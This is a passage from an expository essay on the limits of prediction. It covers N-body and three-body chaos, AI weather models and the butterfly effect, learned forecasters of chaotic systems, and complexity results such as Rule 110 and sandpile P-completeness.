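This hardness comes from a function g that varies on finer and finer scales, with a separate calculation packed into the interval for every possible input. Chaos isn't the cause, since errors hardly grow. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, is analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every arrangement in which no two bodies coincide. For analytic g, Kawamura lists a polynomial-time upper bound, and the power-series method described above is its practical counterpart.

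Prediction can become computationally hard again, however, when the number of bodies grows. In *The Complexity of N-body Simulation*, Reif and Tate (1993) consider n charged particles that repel each other in three dimensions. They prove that deciding whether a particular particle reaches a given ball by a given time is PSPACE-hard. They also give a simulation method that needs only polynomial memory if the particles never come closer together than an exponentially small distance. The method uses time-steps much like Euler's and may need exponentially many of them.

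Reif and Tate's hardness proof starts from an earlier result about a single particle bouncing between mirrors, where the particle's exact position encodes the memory of a computer. They replace each mirror with a charged plate that repels the particle at nearly the same angle. They then replace each plate with a small group of moving particles whose average electric field closely approximates the plate's for an exponentially long time. So unless P equals PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out, no formula that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time gives the paths of all such systems.

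Natural systems are unlikely to contain such arrangements. The particles need starting positions accurate to a number of digits that grows as a power of n, and Reif and Tate warn that quantum effects would disturb real particles. Noise hampers the particle computer as well as the forecaster, because random disturbances in the twentieth digit destroy any data stored there. Neither theorem establishes that a typical star cluster or gas is hard to simulate.

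### Three black holes

Three bodies are enough for severe chaos, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used them as an example of what even a very powerful AI could not predict far ahead. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, measured this chaos by simulating three equal masses, initially at rest, in 1,212 different arrangements. They ran each simulation until one body escaped and left the other two orbiting each other, then ran it backwards. Newton's equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate simulation has to return to its starting point.

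At about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, half of the simulations failed to return. More digits helped, but slowly. The fraction f that failed followed the rule

log₁₀ f = 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15

where ε is the error that the simulation tolerates. Ten more decimal digits roughly halve the number of failures. The average simulation took about 7 hours and the longest took a month, so even the difficult cases were within reach of a computer.

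Boekholt and colleagues then applied the rule to three black holes, each a million times as heavy as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, so they set ε = 10⁻⁵¹, which gives f of about 5%. In up to one in twenty such triples, a change smaller than the Planck length would therefore alter the outcome, and they call these triples fundamentally unpredictable. By the formula used for the pinball, quantum uncertainty blurs the position of a black hole this heavy by a few times 10⁻³⁰ metres, which raises the fraction to about 7%. Realistic measurement error limits prediction far more than either effect. Even an astronomer who knew the positions to within a kilometre would be unable to predict the outcome for more than half of the triples.

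These figures apply to the special case of black-hole triples with no overall rotation, though the researchers expect some rotating triples to amplify errors enormously too. Other triples are much easier to predict. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports that regular and chaotic regions alternate however far one zooms in on the starting conditions, even when neighbouring starts are 1/320 of a Planck length apart. If a triple starts well inside a regular region, a microscopic disturbance does not change what happens to it.

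Computing the statistics of many triples takes much less precision than computing their individual paths. When Boekholt and colleagues simulated the same triples with tolerances of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷⁰, the two runs often gave very different lifetimes for the same triple. But the two distributions of lifetimes did not differ significantly in a statistical test. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is therefore good enough to estimate how long such triples usually last.

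Physicists can also estimate such distributions without following any paths. Statistical theories of the three-body problem, such as the one Nicholas Stone and Nathan Leigh published in 2019, assume that a chaotic triple loses all trace of its starting state except for quantities that cannot change, such as its total energy and rotation. If every way of breaking up that preserves those quantities is equally likely, physicists can calculate how often the escaping body will have a given speed. Chaos makes this calculation easier because it justifies ignoring the other details of the starting state.

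### Neural networks as fast simulators

Breen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the motion of three bodies directly instead of computing it step by step. They generated 9,900 training examples with Brutus, the high-precision program that Boekholt's team also used. Given a time and the starting position of one body, the network returns the positions of all three at that time. It takes about a thousandth of a second and is on average 100,000 times faster than Brutus, occasionally 100 million times faster.

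The range of starting conditions was narrow. All three bodies had the same mass, started at rest and moved in a plane, so two numbers described the initial state. A general three-body system needs 21 before simplification: three masses, nine position coordinates and nine velocity coordinates. The best network covered only 3.9 units of time, and networks trained on longer periods did worse. Breen and colleagues found a median Lyapunov exponent of 1.30, so 3.9 units is about five Lyapunov times. A small error grows roughly 160-fold in that time, so an ordinary simulation could have computed most of these paths without Brutus's extra digits. The network's speed-up over such a simulation would therefore be much smaller than its speed-up over Brutus.

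The network also failed to conserve energy. The error was typically about 1%, but it could reach ten times the total energy during close encounters. An added correction step reduced the typical error to about one part in 100,000. The network is still useful for simulating star clusters, which involves computing huge numbers of brief encounters, but it does not extend how far ahead the motion can be predicted.

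### Forecasting without the equations

More recent learned models can forecast chaotic systems that were not in their training data. For *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) started with 129 chaotic systems from the scientific literature. They altered the systems' parameters, linked them in pairs and kept about 20,000 new systems that passed tests for chaos. They trained a network with 21 million parameters to continue records of these systems, without giving it the equations.

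The test covered 9,300 systems descended from 20 of the original ones, none of which had contributed to the training data. Panda forecast them more accurately than several larger general-purpose forecasting models. It also forecast recordings of a real double pendulum, a crawling worm and a network of electronic circuits better than a rival model that the team had trained further on the same chaotic systems. With the total amount of training data held constant, the error on unseen systems fell as the number of different training systems rose from 156 to about 20,000.

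Panda's forecasts eventually drift towards the average. Lai and colleagues compared long forecasts with the true systems by how often they visited each region of the system's range and how strongly each frequency appeared. At 512 data points, Panda did best on both measures. At 3,072 points, it was still ahead on frequencies, but on regions visited it was slightly behind a version of Chronos, a general forecasting model, trained on the same chaotic data. Chronos tends to copy stretches of the record it has just received, which gives poor predictions of the exact path but fairly realistic long-run behaviour.

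Later work has improved on Panda but has not removed this problem. *ChaosNexus* (2025) trains a model on the same collection of systems as Panda and reports that it forecasts unseen chaotic systems more accurately than its predecessors. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tests Panda on a simulated food chain. Panda's forecasts are accurate for several cycles and then fail, whether or not the populations collapse.

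Lai and colleagues count their horizons in data points, which makes them hard to compare across systems. A common alternative is the valid prediction time, which is the number of Lyapunov times before the forecast error passes a threshold the researchers choose. According to *Position* (2026), a review of how researchers model time series, a forecast that stays valid for about one Lyapunov time is already a good result. Some studies report more than ten, but only for simulated systems without noise. *Position* also warns that the result depends heavily on the threshold.

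The difference follows from the horizon formula. If someone measures a system to within 1% of its range and tolerates an error of 10%, even a perfect model has a horizon of ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times. With data accurate to 16 decimal places, as in a noise-free simulation, the horizon is about 35 Lyapunov times. A learned model has the same limit and adds errors because it only approximates the rule. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) compares models on 135 chaotic systems. The best average valid prediction time was a little over 1, presumably in Lyapunov times, although the models started with about three Lyapunov times of clean data.

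*Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) uses large language models for the same task with less data, forecasting several Lyapunov times ahead from a record only about one Lyapunov time long. A general forecaster of this kind adds little for planets, because astronomers already have the equations and can simulate them accurately. It is more useful for something like the crawling worm, where nobody has the equations and a short recording may be the only data.

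## Weather and the two-week horizon

Meteorologists, like astronomers, have good equations for what they study but no practical way to control it. They can keep measuring it, however, and start each new forecast from fresh observations. Forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes are useful for about ten days. Theory and simulations suggest that each tenfold improvement in the initial measurements would extend this range by less than the one before, and that the total gain is finite. On a pinball table, by contrast, each tenfold improvement would extend the prediction by the same amount of time.

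### Lorenz's finite horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that some fluids obey exact laws and yet look random to any observer whose measurements contain the slightest error. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, from gusts of a few metres to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and the small eddies change much faster than the large ones. An error in the small eddies therefore grows quickly and spreads to eddies of the next size up, where it grows more slowly, and so on up to the largest.

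A short calculation shows why the total time is finite. An eddy of size L whose air moves at speed u turns over in a time of about L/u. Lorenz emphasised a kind of turbulence in which the energy spectrum, the distribution of kinetic energy over eddy sizes, follows a −5/3 power law. In such a flow u grows as L^(1/3), so the turnover time grows as L/L^(1/3), or L^(2/3). Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose that an error which has scrambled the eddies of one size takes one turnover time to scramble those twice as large. If the largest eddies have a turnover time τ₀, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest after

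T = τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ₀

The table assumes that the largest eddies are 5,000 km across and turn over in five days. The five-day turnover time makes the total about two weeks.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Days until it has scrambled the largest eddies |
| --- | --- |
| 2,500 km | 5.0 |
| 1,250 km | 8.1 |
| 625 km | 10.1 |
| 313 km | 11.4 |
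| 156 km | 12.2 |
| 5 km | 13.4 |
| 5 m | 13.5 |

The first halving in the table gains three days, but going from 5 km to 5 m gains about three hours and would take a thousand times as many instruments in each direction.

The result depends on the spectrum. With a steeper power law of −3, u grows in proportion to L, so eddies of every size turn over in the same time and the series has no finite sum. Tsz Yan Leung, in *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?*, notes that Lorenz expected the horizon to become infinite in that case. The atmosphere has both spectra, roughly −3 for weather systems larger than a few hundred kilometres and −5/3 below that. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of whole storm systems. That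 objection weakens the model as a way of calculating the number of days, but prediction is still limited, because the series converges for the small eddies and errors from there eventually reach the large ones.

Detailed simulations support the same mechanism. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, summarise it in three stages. Tiny errors grow extremely fast wherever moist air rises and releases heat, and completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then carry the errors away from the storms. After about two weeks, the errors have grown enough to affect planetary-scale weather patterns. Selz and Craig reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this process, to distinguish it from the ordinary exponential error growth that also occurs in chaotic systems with only a few variables.

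### How many days are left to gain

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. Researchers now distinguish a practical limit, set by the errors in today's initial states, from an intrinsic limit that would remain even if those errors almost disappeared. *What are the Ultimate Limits for Multi-scale Weather Predictability?* puts the practical limit for the middle latitudes at about 10 days and the intrinsic limit at around two weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days.

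*The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* describes a direct test of whether reducing initial uncertainty brings diminishing returns. The researchers ran a global model from 12 real weather situations, reducing the initial uncertainty in steps from 100% of its present size to 0.1%. Perfecting the initial state extended the forecast range by four to five days, and nearly all of that gain came from the first 90% of the reduction.

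Other simulations give somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments with models fine enough to represent individual storm clouds, in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All of these figures are for a perfect model, so they leave out the errors a forecaster's model would add.

Today's forecasts are still some way from the intrinsic limit. In idw's press release *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), the meteorologist Riemer says that errors in the initial state currently reduce forecast accuracy the most, and that forecasters need to measure large-scale winds, temperatures and the jet stream more accurately. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found that large-scale errors alone may often limit regional forecasts. Forecasters estimate the initial state by combining scattered measurements with an earlier forecast,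 and an AI could help by extracting more information from existing observations. But a tenfold reduction in initial error would probably also require better instruments, and after that further effort would gain very little.

### How AI weather models work

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of fluid motion for each one in short time steps. It uses approximate formulas for cloud formation and other processes too small for the grid. An AI weather model replaces most or all of this with a neural network trained on past weather.

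AI weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with a conventional model). ERA5 gives a complete state of the atmosphere for every hour over several decades. So even an AI model that contains no equations of motion is trained on data that come partly from a model that does. The AI model also needs an initial state for each forecast, which so far generally comes from a conventional forecasting centre.

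GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, is a typical example. The small version that Vonich and Hakim use has 36.7 million parameters and divides the globe into a one-degree grid. At each grid point it handles six quantities (such as temperature, humidity and wind) at 13 heights, plus five at the surface, including rainfall. One state of the atmosphere is therefore about 5.4 million numbers. The network takes in two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Each prediction then becomes input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

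During training, a computer adjusts the parameters to reduce a score, which for GraphCast is a weighted squared error:

score = average over times and places of Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − reanalysisⱼ)²

The sum runs over the quantities and heights, and the weights wⱼ set how much each one counts. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a weak storm spread across both routes. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, note that models that produce a single forecast tend to make it too smooth and to underestimate extreme wind and rain.

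Newer models avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together represent the range of possible weather. One common way to train and judge them is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecasts to the outcome) − ½ (average distance between pairs of forecasts)

Lower scores are better. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 0 or 10 degrees, a single forecast of 5 degrees scores 5 either way. An ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 10 scores 5 − 2.5, or 2.5. An ensemble therefore scores better when its spread reflects the real uncertainty, and worse when its spread is wider than that.

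| Model | Method | Time-step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu-Weather | Single forecast from a neural network | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours, with a separate network for each |
| GraphCast | Single forecast from a neural network | 6 hours |
| GenCast | Ensemble, made by turning random noise into possible weather states | 12 hours |
| AIFS-ENS | Ensemble, trained with CRPS | 6 hours |
| NeuralGCM | Conventional equations for large-scale flow, neural network for the rest | 1 hour |

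### Gains in skill and cost

GraphCast outperformed the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). GenCast then extended the approach to ensembles, and its forecasts had sharper and more realistic detail than ensembles made by perturbing GraphCast's inputs. Forecasting centres have since adopted the method. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own AI system, AIFS, operationally since 2025. AIFS also has an ensemble version, AIFS-ENS.

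Chen and colleagues say AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones. The ratio depends heavily on the hardware and on what is being compared. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran both kinds of model on ordinary processors. Each experiment with Pangu-Weather, an AI model, took 16 core-hours. Each experiment with ICON, a conventional German model, took 2,900 core-hours at a similar grid spacing, about 180 times as many. With a 2.5 km grid, ICON needed 1.3 million core-hours for only five forecasts instead of 50.

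AI models have made weather forecasts much faster to produce, with far less computation, and more accurate within the existing horizon, but they have not extended that horizon far. Forecasters often call a forecast useful while its anomaly correlation, the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal, stays above 0.6. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network stay above this level for 9.3 days. AI models also do poorly on unprecedented extremes, because their training data contain no close example.

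Even so, these results weaken arguments from impossibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models need only about 40. The estimate applied to one method, not to forecasting in general. It assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day almost identical to today and copy what came next. Good matches hardly ever turn up because weather has so many variables. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how weather changes over a few hours, so it can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

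### Testing the butterfly effect

If AI models have learned how the atmosphere works, tiny errors should grow in them as they do in a detailed physical simulation. Selz and Craig tested this in 2023 by comparing the AI model Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physical simulation. They started the forecasts on 26 June 2021, when strong thunderstorms were developing over North America, from a set of ECMWF initial states whose slight differences represent current measurement uncertainty. They ran each model once with the full differences and once with the differences reduced to a thousandth of their size. They then tracked how far the winds in the forecasts diverged over three days, using the variance across the forecasts, which grows as the square of the error.

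With full-sized errors, the two models behaved similarly. The variance grew at a rate of about 1.7 per day in ICON, while in Pangu-Weather it shrank during the first day and then grew at 2.2 per day.

When the initial errors were tiny, ICON's variance grew very quickly for the first few hours and then slowed, as Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu-Weather, tiny errors grew at almost the same rate as large ones. After three days the variance was only 3.1 times its initial value, about 100,000 times less than in ICON. Pangu-Weather is therefore chaotic in the way a pinball table is, and anyone who used it to estimate the limits of forecasting would conclude that ever finer measurements could extend forecasts forever.

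In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. Some showed no rapid error growth. Others did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on the type of processor used. Chen and colleagues examined four ensemble models, including AIFS-ENS. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, but the models reproduced the fast initial growth at small scales poorly. Both studies used the same start date as the 2023 test, so much of the evidence comes from a single summer day.

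Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation with broader support, that the training data are too coarse to include small eddies and rapid changes. They tested this in a simplified model of the atmosphere devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. An identical network trained on all the variables, at short intervals, reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. When they ran it in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small errors grew much as they do in ICON, but its useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

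This suggests that the networks learn the average effect of small eddies on large ones without simulating the small eddies. That helps ordinary forecasts because the model does not amplify its own small errors. But disturbances in the real atmosphere grow at the same rate whatever the model leaves out, so the lack of a butterfly effect in the model is not evidence that the atmosphere lacks one.

### Thirty-day forecasts, fitted afterwards

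In a 2025 study, Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit. They asked whether some initial state, close to the one in the reanalysis, would lead GraphCast to a correct forecast weeks ahead, and they used records of the weather that followed to search for it. GraphCast is a neural network, a chain of simple operations, so a computer can work backwards through it to calculate how each input number affects the forecast error. Vonich and Hakim ran a two-day forecast, compared it with the recorded weather, slightly adjusted the roughly 10.8 million input numbers to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. They then extended the forecast by three days and started again from the improved state.

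They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error than the originals on average, and at least 77% less in every case. When they extended the fitting to 32 days for 61 of the start times, the anomaly correlation for the mid-atmosphere pressure pattern stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in the initial state, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation in a physically plausible way.

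Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the method requires the outcome as an input. Vonich and Hakim say so, and claim only that such initial states exist. They think the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, perhaps because small eddies affect large ones more weakly than Lorenz thought.

There are three reasons to doubt that conclusion. The first is that small errors don't grow quickly in GraphCast as they do in the atmosphere, so the experiment uses a model without Lorenz's horizon. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, not with another run of GraphCast. That partly answers the objection, but the fit could still depend on quirks of GraphCast.

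The second reason is that the adjusted states helped a different model much less. On day four, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two input states and has no input for vertical wind. But if the adjustments had mainly corrected errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere, another good model should have benefited more.

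The third comes from Vonich and Hakim themselves. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the initial state alone and instead made small changes to GraphCast, fitted separately to each ten-day stretch of weather. Adjusting only about 90,000 numbers reduced the ten-day error by 86%, as much as adjusting the initial state had. An error reduction from adjusting the initial state therefore cannot show that the initial state caused the error.

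They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the initial state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under this rule, the initial-state changes alone reduced GraphCast's ten-day error in the mid-atmosphere pressure pattern by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Changes that help both models are more likely to correct real errors in the initial state, though the two models could share a bias from their common training data. Vonich and Hakim also kept the original initial state and fitted a separate correction to GraphCast for each day of the forecast. This reduced the error over the ten days as a whole by 87%, compared with 79% for adjusting only the initial state. But such a flexible fit can more easily match the peculiarities of one stretch of weather without correcting any real fault in the model. They write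 that this makes them less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, even though those forecasts did not use daily corrections.

Even if the original reading were right, it would be hard to apply to real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim found that small errors in GraphCast double about once a day. To stay small for 32 days, an error would have to start roughly four billion times smaller than its final size, which is why they needed high-precision arithmetic for the longest fits. No weather station measures anything that finely. A convincing demonstration would be 20-day forecasts that used only observations available when they were issued and consistently beat ordinary forecasts.

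### Seasons and climate

Averages stay predictable for longer than individual storms. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which ensemble forecasts kept some skill for up to about 23 days, because averaging many forecasts cancels much of the random error. Seasonal forecasts can extend further because they rely on slower parts of the system, especially the ocean. An unusually warm tropical Pacific changes the odds of a wet winter in some regions for months, so a forecaster can say that a wet winter is more likely without knowing the weather on any particular day.

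Climate is the long-run statistics of weather, and simulations can estimate those statistics much as Laskar's thousands of planetary runs estimated the chance of a collision. The hard part is predicting how the statistics will change when the atmosphere's composition does. The initial state hardly matters for this prediction. The main obstacles are the computation that fine grids require and imperfect knowledge of processes such as cloud formation.

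AI models have begun to reduce the computation needed for climate simulation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that networks trained on the output of detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' main statistics. They are more cautious about a changing climate, because simplified learned models that lack some of the system's variables fail to reproduce the climate's response to outside influences. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) finds that GraphCast and AIFS can become unstable in long runs, as false energy builds up at small scales and spreads to larger ones. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora were much steadier, and gradually removed even strong noise that the researchers had added to the initial state.

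### Steering storms

Since small changes in the atmosphere can have large effects, a few researchers have asked whether people could control the weather by choosing those changes, as has been done with simpler chaotic systems. The meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed this in 2002. He and his colleagues later calculated changes to the initial state of a simulated hurricane that would shift its path.

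In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun applied repeated small pushes to Lorenz's best-known chaotic system, which has three variables and traces a path shaped like a butterfly's two wings. Their controller made an ensemble of forecasts using only imperfect measurements of the system. When some forecasts crossed to the other wing, it pushed the system slightly towards a forecast that did not, which kept the system on the chosen wing.

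A hurricane is far more complex than a three-variable model, and somebody would still have to deliver the pushes. Heating or cooling a large mass of air by even a degree takes an enormous amount of energy, so a practical scheme would depend on finding places where a much smaller push is enough. AI models look well suited to this search because they are fast and a computer can work backwards through them. The calculation Vonich and Hakim used to match recorded weather could instead be used to look for changes that would make a storm miss a city. In *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, J. C.-H. Leung (2026) studied how initial disturbances change Pangu-Weather's forecasts of Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag path in 2023, and considered what this implies for possible interventions in tropical cyclones.

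The tests above show why such plans would be unreliable at present. A steering plan depends on predicting how tiny disturbances grow, which most AI models badly misjudge. Adjustments calculated with GraphCast also lost most of their effect in Pangu-Weather, and might lose as much in the real atmosphere. Frequent measurements and corrections would reduce both problems if each correction could act before the storm moved on. Trials would also be difficult to learn from. If a storm turned away after an intervention, nobody could run the same storm again without it, so researchers would need many storms to establish whether the pushes worked.

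## Cellular automata and proofs that no shortcut exists

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all follow one simple rule. An observer can know that rule exactly and, unlike a weather forecaster, can also know the initial state exactly, so computation is the only possible obstacle to prediction. Mathematicians have proved that some automata and other idealised systems allow no shortcut, or at most a modest one. These theorems are the strongest support for the argument against prediction because they apply to every possible method.

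### Rule 110 by hand

In the simplest automata, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules, which researchers call elementary. The eight results, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. For Rule 110 they are 01101110, which is binary for 110.

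| Left cell, cell, right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the rule more simply: a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, the first seven steps are:

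| Step | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

Between steps 4 and 5, for example, the three inner 1s of the block 11111 turn into 0s, and the 0 just left of the block turns into a 1. In longer runs, small patterns travel along the row at different speeds and change when they collide. Cook proved that these collisions can carry out any computation if the starting row encodes the program. So no algorithm can answer every question about what Rule 110 eventually does, because such an algorithm would also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

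### A theorem about every program

The time hierarchy theorem, which separates P from EXPTIME, also applies to smaller differences in time. For example, some problems that can be solved in about n³ steps cannot be solved in only n². The proof outlined earlier, in which one program contradicts every faster one, uses a technique called diagonalisation. It can be pictured using a table with a row for every program that answers yes or no, and a column for the text of every program. Each entry is the row program's answer when given the column's text as input.

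| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program A | **yes** | no | no |
| Program B | no | **no** | yes |
| Program C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Program D | no | yes | no |

Program D always gives the opposite of the bold entry, so it disagrees with A on A's text, with B on B's text, and so on through the list. D finds each bold entry by running that program on its own text for up to n³ steps. Any program that needs only n² steps finishes within that limit if its text is long enough, and a programmer can lengthen any text by adding lines that do nothing. So no n²-step program solves the same problem as D, although D solves it in little more than n³ steps.

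This limit applies to any AI that runs on an ordinary computer, unless programs that use random numbers and make rare errors can solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time. Few computer scientists think this is possible, but nobody has ruled it out.

Program D is artificial, but chess is a natural problem with the same property. Each square of an n × n board is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements. A computer can find perfect play by listing every arrangement and working backwards from the finished games. Going from an 8 × 8 board to a 9 × 9 board makes this list about 10¹⁹ times longer. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no method can avoid exponential growth in computing time, by showing that positions on large boards can encode any exponential-time computation.

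Gorard (2018), in *The Slowdown Theorem*, applies diagonalisation to physical systems that contain a computer. If every such system had a fast predictor, the computer inside could run the predictor on the whole system and then steer the system to a different final state, making the prediction wrong. Gorard concludes that at least one such system has no faster predictor. His definition needs repair because it concerns a single fixed input, for which a machine could have the answer stored. The argument also requires a system that can run the forecast and act against it, so it doesn't apply to planets or sandpiles, which contain no such computer.

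### Problems that extra processors barely speed up

Most simulations of physical systems take polynomial time, so the time hierarchy theorem doesn't make them infeasible. The remaining question is whether a predictor can find a later state without computing every step in between. The value of a Rule 110 cell after t steps can depend on a triangle of earlier cells. Filling in that triangle takes t² updates, or t rounds with enough processors working in parallel.

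Some automata allow a predictor to skip ahead. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. When the number of steps is a power of two, the same rule applies to the two starting cells that many places away on either side. A cell's value after 1,048,576 (2^20) steps therefore depends on only two cells of the starting row.

The class NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve in time that grows as a power of log n, where n is the input size, using a polynomial number of processors. For t = 1,000,000 steps, log₂ t is about 20, so a method that needed (log₂ t)² rounds would take about 400 rounds instead of a million. NC lies inside P, and most experts believe it is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

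Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete by showing that the automaton can simulate any computer with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. Earlier constructions took exponentially many steps, so they did not rule out a shortcut. If simulating t steps of a computer takes 2ᵗ steps of Rule 110, a method that predicts Rule 110 in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps would still take about t steps, which is no faster than the original computation.

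Sandpiles show how the answer can depend on dimension. In the standard model, each site on a grid holds some grains. A site with at least as many grains as it has neighbours topples, sending one grain to each. On a line, the threshold is two. The row 0111121110 takes 20 topplings, in eight rounds, to settle into 1111011111. Moore and Nilsson (1999), in *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles*, found a shortcut for this case. Each toppling sends one grain left and one right, so the centre of mass stays put. If the 2 is at position t and the nearest 0s on either side are at z₁ and z₂, the final 0 is at

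z₁ + z₂ − t = 1 + 10 − 6 = 5

Moore and Nilsson proved that prediction is P-complete in three dimensions, where a site topples once it holds six grains. A line of sites with five grains each works like a fuse, because each toppling sets off the next. Where two fuses meet a third, a central site with four grains acts as an AND gate, because it topples only if both incoming fuses fire. If the central site has five grains, one fuse is enough to topple it, so it acts as an OR gate. Fuses can pass over and under each other in three dimensions, so these parts can form any circuit. In two dimensions fuses cannot cross in this way, and the problem was still open when *Computational Complexity of Avalanches in the Kadanoff two-dimensional Sandpile Model* (2010) proved P-completeness for a related model.

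P-complete problems need not take long to solve. Moore and Nilsson's bound implies that a three-dimensional sandpile with a million sites settles after at most about 15 billion topplings, which an ordinary computer can simulate in minutes. The theorem concerns the worst case, in which someone has placed the grains to form a circuit, so randomly placed grains may be easier to predict.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same limit applies to neural networks with a fixed number of layers. A transformer, the network behind most language models, does a fixed number of sequential steps each time it runs, however wide its layers are. If P-complete problems resist parallel computing, as is conjectured but not proved, a single run cannot solve them in general. Letting the model write out intermediate steps and read them back removes this restriction.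 Diffusion models, which refine an answer over many rounds, remain restricted if the network inside them has a fixed depth. The paper calls the restricted networks "provably incapable" of solving such problems in general, but its proof assumes the conjecture. It also notes that most practical cases may be easier than the worst case, and that an approximate answer is often enough.

### Computational irreducibility

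Wolfram's claim is much broader than these theorems. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that the computations in nature, people and AI systems are "at most equivalent in their sophistication". If so, no predictor can systematically outrun a complex system. In his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram's answer is "inevitably and firmly no".

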